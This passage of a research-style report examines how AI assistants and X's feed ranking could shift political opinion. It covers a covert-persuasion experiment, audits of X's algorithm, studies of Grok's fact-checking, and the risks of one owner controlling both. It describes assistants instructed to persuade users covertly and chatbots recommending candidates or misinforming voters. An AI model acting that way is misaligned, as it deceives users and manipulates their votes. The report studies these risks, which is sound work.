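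*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May, ranking 66th among 189 topics. It presumably used a narrower definition of politics than the one behind the 5.75%. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states with primary elections in May, the political share rose by about a fifth.

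The rise before the general election was far larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. That is about ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity reached only a little over 1% of use in the weeks before the 2024 vote, although that figure includes use by software developers and doesn't isolate a single day. The effects of arguments that reach people during such a surge have little time to fade before the vote.

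Political use also looks rarer when measured by share of conversations than by share of people. In the UBI experiment, only 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms, but that came to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, or nearly one for every two participants. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, in which 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections. That is roughly 20 million people, or about one in six chatbot users. Most of those seeking election information wanted to know about candidates or issues.

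The 8% may leave out people who come across political content while looking up something else. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about 42% of chatbot users search for information with chatbots. She also found that chatbots recommended candidates and gave wrong information about voting, so an assistant can affect how people vote even if nobody has told it to persuade.

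People who raise politics with an assistant are likely to be more interested in it than average, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. That is probably truer of a presidential race than of the contests where voters most want help. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude for help with judicial races and ballot measures, on which many voters have no opinion yet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor and many lesser races. Still undecided, he uploaded the ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values.

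Figures for Claude also may not generalize to other assistants. People who tag Grok under a post on X have often just been reading about the news, so politics could easily make up a larger share of Grok's conversations than of Claude's.

### Where the experiment could mislead

Several features of the UBI experiment probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it would usually be. Opinions about UBI are loosely held, so a covert campaign about abortion or a well-known candidate should achieve less. The researchers paid people to hold ten conversations a week, which gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than casual use would. They also chose the models partly for their ability to use those chances. In a separate test before the launch, a single overt conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, so the small covert effect is probably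 not due to weak models.

Other features could make the experiment understate what a determined company might achieve. The instruction was deliberately discreet, and a second program deleted some closing paragraphs in which the mention of UBI seemed forced. Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, whereas a company that owns an assistant could also use post-training, which made models considerably more persuasive in the UK experiments. They also didn't feed the assistant biased sources about UBI. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, and someone who has relied on the same one for years might trust it more. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who did leaned Democratic, which could have affected the results in either direction.

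A company could also have its assistant lean left or right on every political question instead of just one policy. The UBI experiment didn't test this. A broad slant would reach more conversations because it wouldn't depend on a single subject coming up, but it would also give users and outside researchers many more chances to notice it.

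## How the ranking of a social feed affects political views

A social network, unlike an assistant, can easily show political material to people who never asked for it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first posts in several hundred American users' X feeds in 2023 and classified about half of those posts as political. The owner of a feed is therefore much less limited by low exposure than the covert assistant was in the UBI experiment.

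### From candidate posts to a finished feed

X's default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts. X first published parts of its ranking code in 2023 and released a redesigned system in January 2026, when Musk promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In its notes on the May release, X (2026) describes how the system builds a feed.

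The system first gathers posts that it might show the user. One program collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts, representing the user and each post as lists of numbers and retrieving the posts whose numbers best fit the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

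A model called Phoenix then takes the user's past likes, replies and shares and estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of more than a dozen ways. Some reactions count in a post's favor, such as liking it or following its author. Others count against it, such as blocking the author or choosing "not interested". The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

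score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The ranking system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of strangers' posts, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. Final filters then remove deleted posts, spam and violent content.

X withheld its ranking algorithm's weights in January "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It published them in August, along with much more of the code, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with an AI model's help, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in a recent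 release, while a predicted like was worth 0.708.

Suppose Phoenix gives a post a 10% chance of a like and a 0.15% chance of "not interested". If the weight of a like stays at 0.708, those two reactions add up to 0.0708 − 0.0648 = 0.006 with the August penalty. With the later penalty, they add up to 0.0708 − 0.0836 = −0.013, and the post drops below its competitors.

Phoenix is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies language models, and X adapted its code from Grok-1, an early Grok model that xAI had released publicly. But Phoenix is separate from the Grok chatbot. It learns from records of what users did, and it outputs probabilities rather than text. It has no system prompt, so an instruction like the ones that derailed Grok in 2025 would not change which posts rank highly. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, was therefore speaking loosely when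 he told Engadget that the score now depends on "how likely Grok thinks" a user is to like a post, since the prediction comes from Phoenix.

X also runs a service called Grox, which uses AI classifiers to sort posts into categories and flag spam and rule-breaking. Its labels can affect how many people see a post, regardless of what Phoenix predicts.

### Where an owner could tilt the ranking

An owner could intervene at any of these steps. It could limit which strangers' posts become candidates, change the weights, define spam in a way that catches more of one side's posts, or edit the records Phoenix learns from. It could also multiply the scores of chosen authors, which X has done for commercial reasons. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone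 else. If the people who pay for X lean to one side, this boost has a political effect even if nobody intended one.

Published code would reveal a rule that named a party, but not a bias the model had learned in training. The code specifies how Phoenix combines millions of numbers, and training sets those numbers. Suppose X had boosted one party's posts for several months. People can only like posts they see, so the records from those months would contain extra likes for that party, and a model trained on them might keep favoring it after the boost ended. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that he would want to see the training data for this reason.

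X published no trained model in January. In May it released a miniature one with two layers, which showed how the program runs but not how X ranks posts. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger, and Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker themselves. But *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of that release, lists Phoenix's live trained weights and the prompts for Grox among the omissions. With the full model, researchers could compare the scores of pairs of posts that differed only in their politics.

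They would also need to know that X runs the model it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). One check wouldn't be reliable for long, since X can adjust the weights while the system is running, as a technical guide by nisalrenuja explains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of the 2023 release that platforms change their weights often and that published values soon go out of date.

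Bekavac and Mayer studied the version of the feed's code that X published in 2025, before the redesign. They traced each decision back from the finished feed and found 13 places where working code depended on something X had not released. They also found that Grok could label each post as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code described the label as "used only for metrics tracking", and none of the released code used it to rank posts. X could have used such labels to favor one side, but it would also need something like them to check whether its feed was already doing so.

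Social Media Today reports that X has begun testing a tool that shows some users which labels limit the reach of their posts. Researchers might find a political pattern if they pooled labels from thousands of users, since one person's labels can't reveal one.

### What happened when people switched the ranking on

Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed's influence from July to September 2023. They could do this without X's cooperation because X let users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

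At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on and one that switched it off.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
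| Consider investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on increased the weight people gave to subjects such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). The share who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and sentiment against Zelensky rose by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). These figures differ slightly from the table because of rounding.

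Across all the questions about policy and current events, views moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. That is about a third of the effect of one overt conversation about UBI, and more than three times the effect of eight weeks with an assistant instructed to persuade covertly. The feed had a larger effect than the covert assistant despite having no known persuasive aim, though the comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed.

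People did not change their party identification or their feelings towards the two parties, and the estimated effect on a combined measure of these was almost exactly zero. A conservative shift on current issues could still affect how someone votes, but the experiment didn't measure votes.

These effects are estimated from about 1,200 of the 4,965 participants, because only those who started on the chronological feed could have the algorithm switched on. The smaller sample is why the intervals are so wide. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, while Democrats hardly changed, but the groups are too small to be sure.

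### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

People who gave up the algorithmic feed finished the study with nearly the same views as those who kept it. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed, enough for an equal and opposite change to show up clearly.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. If they then switched to the chronological feed, they would still see the activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows.

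To check this, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 points higher for those who spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who didn't. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which kinds of accounts people followed.

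The table fits this account. The three groups that had used the algorithm that year gave similar answers, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. But nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that the effect lasts rather than observing it.

The two starting groups also differed, since people had chosen their own feeds. Chronological users were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who reject a default setting may differ in other ways that a survey doesn't capture.

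Another difficulty is that the algorithmic feed is X's default, so many of the chronological users had probably used it before opting out. If following new accounts makes the effect last, these users should already have shown it when the study began. The effect may wear off over a longer period, or the 2023 algorithm may have promoted accounts that earlier versions had not.

The algorithm also changed what people saw less than the change in opinion might suggest. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, probably because Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample by more than two to one. Among Republicans and independents, whose views moved most, the conservative share of political posts was only about 2 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed.

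The kinds of accounts in the feed changed much more. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. This shift may have influenced readers more than the modest rise in conservative posts did, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because the algorithm made both changes at once.

### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

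A larger project had suggested that ranking hardly affects political views. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes, as Gauthier and colleagues recount.

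The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The Meta experiment by Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no effect on political views either. Both studies also found no change in polarization. If the accounts people chose to follow preserve the algorithm's earlier influence, the Meta experiment would have missed that influence.

It could also matter that politics is a larger part of what people do on X, and that X's algorithm favored one side in 2023. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might push individual users in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had altered its ranking during the election study, which would make the study's results a poor guide to Facebook's normal feed.

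The accounts people follow can't easily explain every null result from 2020. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that in another experiment from the same project, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, and attitudes did not measurably change. Those users saw less of this material even if they followed the same sources as before. Showing people less of what they already believe may be a weak treatment, or Facebook posts may have had little influence in a year when most voters had already made up their minds. The effects on X could also be smaller than estimated, because the estimates rest on so few people.

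Experiments that paid people to leave Facebook altogether had somewhat larger effects. Leaving in 2018 reduced polarization, and leaving before the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, though that second result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results are consistent with the explanation from X, because someone who leaves a network stops seeing both the accounts they follow and the algorithm's suggestions.

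### Reordering posts by what they say

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a more targeted change, again without X's help. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feed as it loaded. A language model picked out posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved those posts up or down. They reported in *Science* that the reordering changed how participants felt about the opposing party.

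Switching X's whole algorithm on or off had not changed those feelings. One possible reason is that the algorithm adds entertainment and posts by activists and removes news, and the effects of some of these changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content and measured the attitude it was most likely to affect.

An owner could easily copy their method. Older ranking systems relied mostly on signals such as the number of likes, whereas a language model can sort posts by the position they take. X already uses AI classifiers to label posts for other purposes. But the experiment concerned hostility between parties, and making people angrier at the other side is different from winning them over to a policy or candidate.

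### A rightward tilt without a proven motive

Twitter's feed already favored the right before Musk bought the company in 2022. A study by Twitter's own researchers (Huszár et al., 2022) found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The 2023 experiment took place after Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump.

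Later audits of X also found that its recommendations favored the right. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from Election Day in November 2024. An AI agent controlled each account, playing one of 14 invented people and choosing which posts to like and whom to follow. The "For You" feed amplified right-leaning posts compared with the "Following" feed, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones. Right-leaning personas saw fewer left-leaning posts in "For You" than in "Following", while left-leaning personas saw more right-leaning posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a similar audit with 120 automated accounts during the campaign, in which X's recommendations to non-followers benefited right-leaning accounts the most.

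Automated accounts let researchers hold a user's behavior constant, which they can't do with real people. Researchers can use these accounts to measure what X recommends, but not whether anyone believes it.

A ranking system can favor one political side without being instructed to. If posts from one side attract more replies and shares, a system that rewards those reactions will spread them further. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* cites research by Milli and colleagues (2025) in which Twitter's algorithm amplified divisive posts that users said they did not want. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) describes two test accounts that followed similar numbers of politicians from each of the eight major parties. Their default feeds contained more posts from the far-right AfD than from any other party, but X also gave disproportionate prominence to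 the left-wing populist BSW. This result fits a system that favors provocative posts at least as well as it fits a plan to help the right.

None of these studies shows that Musk or anyone at X chose the tilt for political reasons, but they don't rule it out. An owner could choose ranking weights because they help one political side, or notice an accidental tilt and leave it alone.

All of these studies also tested earlier ranking systems. The 2023 experiment ran when X still relied on many hand-written rules, and X says Phoenix has since replaced nearly all of those rules. The current feed could lean further right than the old one, less far right, or left.

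## What is added when the feed and the assistant have one owner

A slanted feed and a slanted assistant could both influence the same person even if two unrelated companies ran them. Joint ownership adds to that influence only if one owner can move opinion further with both tools than two separate owners could. The best evidence comes from X, where many of Grok's answers are public and researchers can see what prompted them.

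### Openings from the feed

The covert assistant in the UBI experiment rarely had a chance to argue; X users raise politics with Grok far more often. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 public requests to Grok, with its replies, from the twelve weeks after users could first tag it in March 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, so an earlier post had usually prompted them. Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges. In Anthropic's count of Claude conversations, even the broad category that includes public policy and social issues made up only 5.75%.

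The two figures are not strictly comparable. Bobek and colleagues could count one exchange under several topics, covered the whole world, and left out private chats with Grok, which are probably less political. People who argue about politics on X may also ask about politics in any assistant they use. But differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold gap. In the UBI experiment, suggested topics on the home screen also seemed to bring more people to the subject.

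These requests also give the assistant a better chance to persuade than most. Someone who asks whether a post about a border bill is true wants to read about that bill. The exchange is therefore more like the pilot in which a one-sided assistant discussed social media, and did change opinions, than like an answer about household budgets that includes a remark about UBI.

An assistant can benefit from these openings without sharing an owner with the network. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs an account on X that users can tag just as they tag Grok. Shared ownership guarantees Grok a place on X, including the button on individual posts. It also gives Grok's owner control over which posts people see, and therefore some influence over which claims they ask about.

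### A referee in public threads

For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads, containing about 1.1 million posts, in which Grok took part between March and October 2025. The most common subjects included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. They concluded that people often call on Grok as an authority to settle political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was best on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok chose Peter Obi.

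The study does not count how often this happens. It highlights the ten largest of 1,112 subjects, and the conclusion about settling disputes comes from reading examples. Bobek and colleagues' random sample gives a better sense of proportion. In about 18% of requests, users asked Grok to verify something, and in another 12.5% they brought it into a debate, for example by asking who was right. In the largest group, 37%, they simply wanted information. People who appeared in the sample more than once were more likely to bring Grok into debates (19% of their requests, compared with 10% for everyone else).

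Few people other than the user who asked see a typical answer from Grok. Its median reply had 44 views and no likes. Migliarini and colleagues estimated that Grok's posts drew 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same thread. Bobek and colleagues also report that 77% of users asked Grok only once. That share is probably too high, since the researchers had only a sample of replies and someone who asked ten times might appear in it once.

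The median is a poor guide to total readership, however. Grok's replies in the larger collection averaged 39 likes each, which suggests that a few answers under popular posts reach most of the audience. Because X also controls how its app arranges a thread, it could make Grok's answers much more prominent than they were in 2025 without changing their wording, which the owner of a separate assistant could not do.

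Public answers also have some benefits. Correcting a stranger online often leads to insults. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) found, in a small sample of 100 replies, that people who called on Grok to make the correction received less personal hostility.

### Verdicts on posts that the owner distributes

When someone asks Grok whether a post on X is true, the company that owns both is judging a claim its own network carried. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.7 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts, which implies a total of more than 20 million.

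People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. But users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats, and both assistants were more likely to rate the Republican posts inaccurate. If xAI was trying to make Grok protect Republican posts in 2025, it had little success, though Grok could still have been more lenient toward them than a neutral checker.

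Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had checked. For 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false, and the remaining disagreements were milder. Renault and colleagues first compared both assistants with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok matched the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans matched one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of their paper, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), used 188 posts and three hired professionals. Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

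Grok's verdicts were about as close to a professional fact-checker's as another professional's were. This is partly because the posts were hard to judge, and when honest checkers disagree this often, a deliberately slanted verdict would be hard to spot. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), based on about 130,000 posts, reports that Grok also gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts on breaking news during the war that June.

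Grok's answers do not always favor its owner's network. When a user asked why X had restricted opposition accounts in Turkey, Grok replied that the company complied with Turkish law to avoid a ban. It added that this "aligns with Erdogan's censorship goals", referring to Turkey's president. One exchange proves little about the others, but a company carefully protecting itself would probably have prevented that answer.

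### Whether people believe the verdicts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether an assistant's politics affects how much people trust its verdicts. They built two chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles and searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*. The other had right-leaning instructions and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to use a fact-checking site where possible. The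 705 American participants saw examples of each chatbot's sources but were not told its politics.

Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated their trust again. In the first experiment, 412 people used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the rest. In the second, 293 people picked a chatbot and kept it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust.

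| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict from a chatbot reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. The chatbots were right at least 80% of the time in every category, so they helped overall. But an owner could apparently use the same tool to discredit an accurate story.

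The chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. In the first experiment, people who saw the chatbot as politically distant gained less trust in true headlines that were awkward for their own side. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics had no detectable effect on how much trust fell. Given a choice, however, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

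The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. No control group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change could come from rating a headline a second time or from guessing what the researchers wanted. The chatbots' errors also weren't randomly assigned to headlines, and the headlines they got wrong may have been unusually hard for people too.

The finding that politics hardly mattered seems to conflict with the partisan split over Grok. The most likely explanation is that people already know Grok and Musk, whereas the participants in He and colleagues' study were using its chatbots for the first time. A slanted assistant with an unfamiliar name might therefore persuade more of the people who disagree with its slant than Grok can.

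AI verdicts may also influence people whom other fact-checkers do not. In September 2025, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated feed. Checks by AI and checks by other users each reduced their engagement with misleading political posts more than checks by independent fact-checkers did.

### The decline of Community Notes

X already had a system for users to check posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts, and X displays a note only if contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. The volunteers make the judgments, although X runs the software. If users turn to Grok instead, a model that the company trains and instructs makes those judgments.

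Activity in Community Notes fell after Grok joined X's threads. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before the launch to project activity without Grok. In the three months after the launch, there were significantly fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings than projected. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also noticed the fall but said their data could not show that Grok caused it.

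There are other possible causes. The program was already declining slowly, and Indicator reports signs of fatigue among the volunteers, who never see about 90% of their notes published. Bobek and colleagues found that posts people asked Grok about more often were just as likely as others to receive a helpful note. That doesn't rule out substitution, because volunteers who left the program altogether would stop writing notes on all posts, including those nobody had asked Grok about.

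By early 2026, Grok was the only check on most of the posts that people questioned. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February, and only 3.3% had a displayed Community Note. Grok usually answered in about a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, whereas X never displays Community Notes that do so. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true, so many people had doubted something that was probably correct. To check these verdicts, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the cases to one of Perplexity's models. Where that model could reach a decision, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, so most of Grok's clear verdicts do not seem peculiar to xAI. However, only 30% of Grok's answers named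 a source or gave a link.

Automation has also changed Community Notes. Eight AI contributors wrote half of the notes displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* calculates that the AI contributors' notes needed 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for notes by people. Other users still rate the notes, so the system remains a partial check on the company even when software writes the notes.

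### Data that passes between the network and the assistant

In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots (Meta, 2025). People who use Meta AI cannot opt out, according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025).

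The policy has limits. Meta says it does not use conversations about political views, religion, health and several other sensitive subjects to show people ads. Its announcement contains no such promise about posts, so a user who asks about immigration could in principle be shown more posts about it as a result. Conversations on WhatsApp do not affect a user's other accounts unless the user has linked the accounts. When Meta made the change, it left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech*.

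Data also flows from the network to the assistant. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares Facebook's old and new privacy policies. Under the new one, Meta can use people's posts and comments to improve its AI and to personalize what the AI tells them. The policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user.

X trains Grok on users' public posts and their conversations with Grok unless they change a setting. X says people who opt out can still use Grok. The Swiss data protection authority, the FDPIC, concluded that offering this choice was enough to comply with Swiss law. In the European Union, X agreed in 2024 to permanently stop training Grok on users' public posts, according to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission nevertheless opened an inquiry in April 2025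 into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' posts for training.

In the UK experiments, no method of personalization added more than 1 point to a model's persuasive effect. Those models had far less data than a network holds, and that data would be most worrying if it let an assistant find the perfect argument for each person. But there is little reason yet to assume that more data would make a large difference.

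An owner might gain more by using the network's data to decide whom to approach and when than by using it to tailor arguments to each person. The owner can often infer who is undecided, who lives in a close district and who has just started reading about a ballot measure. It could show only those people a post that prompts them to ask the assistant a question. The assistant could then use the same general arguments on all of them.

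The owner could also use the network to see whether an argument worked. In the UK experiments, the researchers had to pay people for ratings to train the model that picked the most persuasive draft replies. The owner of a network could instead train on users' behavior, such as whether they followed a candidate or shared different posts after a conversation with the assistant. Behavior is a noisier signal than a survey answer, but the owner would have far more of it. There is no evidence that X or Meta has tried this.

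### The argument in four premises

The case for a distinct danger from joint ownership can be put as follows:

1. The owner can slant the feed and the assistant in the same direction.
2. The feed and the assistant reach many of the same people.
3. Controlling both exposes people to more persuasion, or makes the slant harder to notice, than separate control would.
4. Rival services and independent checks do not cancel the extra effect.

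If all four are true, an integrated owner can move opinion further than two separate owners could with the same tools.

There is good evidence for the first premise, which is about ability, because one company can change both Grok's system prompt and X's ranking weights at will. This does not show whether an owner would use that ability. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) looked for signs of such use in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. They compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates from each sentence whether the author supports conservatives or liberals.

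In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats'. The shift was larger for politicians with more conservative voting records. But it was not clearly larger for Republicans whose campaigns benefited from spending by America PAC, Musk's political fund. Their biographies moved right by 0.172 on the program's scale, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without that spending.

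Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' existing positions instead of favoring a party. That is a little generous to Grokipedia, because on average Republicans' biographies moved to the right and Democrats' did not move. The comparison of campaigns also involved only 58 politicians, too few to rule out modest favoritism. Still, the study found no evidence that Musk used his model to help these candidates, though he had a motive and could have done it discreetly.

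The second premise holds for only some users, because most people on X don't use Grok's AI features in a given month. The users who ask Grok to check posts are disproportionately Republican, so many of them may already agree with Musk and be hard to persuade further. Audience overlap can also reduce an owner's total influence, as it did for a single owner of three channels in Martin and Yurukoglu's model of cable news.

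Owning both the feed and the assistant very likely increases exposure, because the feed can raise a subject and an assistant beside each post makes it easy to ask about. Two separate companies could do some of this by contract, much as Western Union and the Associated Press did, but they would have to agree on the political aim and share data, and more people would know about the plan.

The claim about detection is much less certain. Suppose a feed shows someone a misleading post about a tax bill and the same company's assistant confirms it. The person may think two sources agree. Another company's assistant might have contradicted the post and alerted them. This protection works only if that assistant has a different slant, and the models in Wang's study often shared one even though different companies had made them.

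A shared slant that comes from common training text is less of a substitute for joint ownership on subjects that matter to one firm. Competing companies have no obvious reason to share X's position on a lawsuit against X, but an integrated owner could slant both the feed and the assistant on such a subject.

Joint ownership can also make a slant easier to notice. Researchers can search Grok's public replies, and users who know that Musk owns both services can discount both. The partisan response to Grok's name suggests that some already do. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings removed only part of ChatGPT's effect, and distrust does little to protect an owner's supporters, or users of an assistant whose owner has no clear political reputation.

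The fourth premise depends on whether people use the alternatives they have. X users can tag Perplexity in the same thread, and anyone can open another assistant, at least where the network's owner doesn't block rivals. But people in He and colleagues' second experiment mostly chose the chatbot closer to their own politics, so competition may give each side an assistant that suits its views and leave few people comparing the two. Community Notes, another possible check, is slow and rarely covers the posts that people ask about. On present evidence, these checks would weaken an owner's extra influence but not eliminate it.

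The evidence indicates that owning both the feed and the assistant adds persuasive power, mostly through greater exposure, but no one has measured how much. It is plausible that each channel also makes claims in the other more believable, but this has not been tested directly.

### An experiment on the two together

The studies described so far changed one channel at a time. Gauthier and colleagues switched X's ranking on and off but did not alter Grok. In the study by He and colleagues, the researchers altered the chatbot and chose the headlines themselves. The UBI experiment came closest, but it gave the new home-screen features to everyone instead of assigning them at random.

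A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups. One would have a neutral feed and a neutral assistant, one a slanted feed only, one a slanted assistant only, and one both. After several weeks, the researchers would measure opinions on the chosen subject and calculate

extra effect = (both slanted − assistant slanted) − (feed slanted − neither slanted).

If the slanted feed alone moved opinion by 3 points, the slanted assistant alone by 2 and the two together by 6, the extra effect of combining them would be (6 − 2) − (3 − 0) = 1 point. Zero would mean that the effects simply add up, and a negative result would mean that they overlap, as in the model of cable news.

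The four-group experiment would show how the two channels combine, but separate owners with the same slant would get the same result. To isolate what joint ownership adds, the researchers need a fifth group, in which the assistant can see which posts the feed has shown and can defend them. They should also tell a random half of the participants that one company runs both services, to measure how much that knowledge protects them, and record whether participants noticed a slant or looked for a second opinion.

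Outsiders could build most of this already. Piccardi and colleagues reordered real X feeds with a browser extension, and Velez and colleagues ran a working assistant for eight weeks. The main obstacle is the number of people required. With n people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the extra effect is 2/√n standard deviations, twice that of the average effect of either channel. Detecting an extra effect of the same size therefore takes four times as many people.

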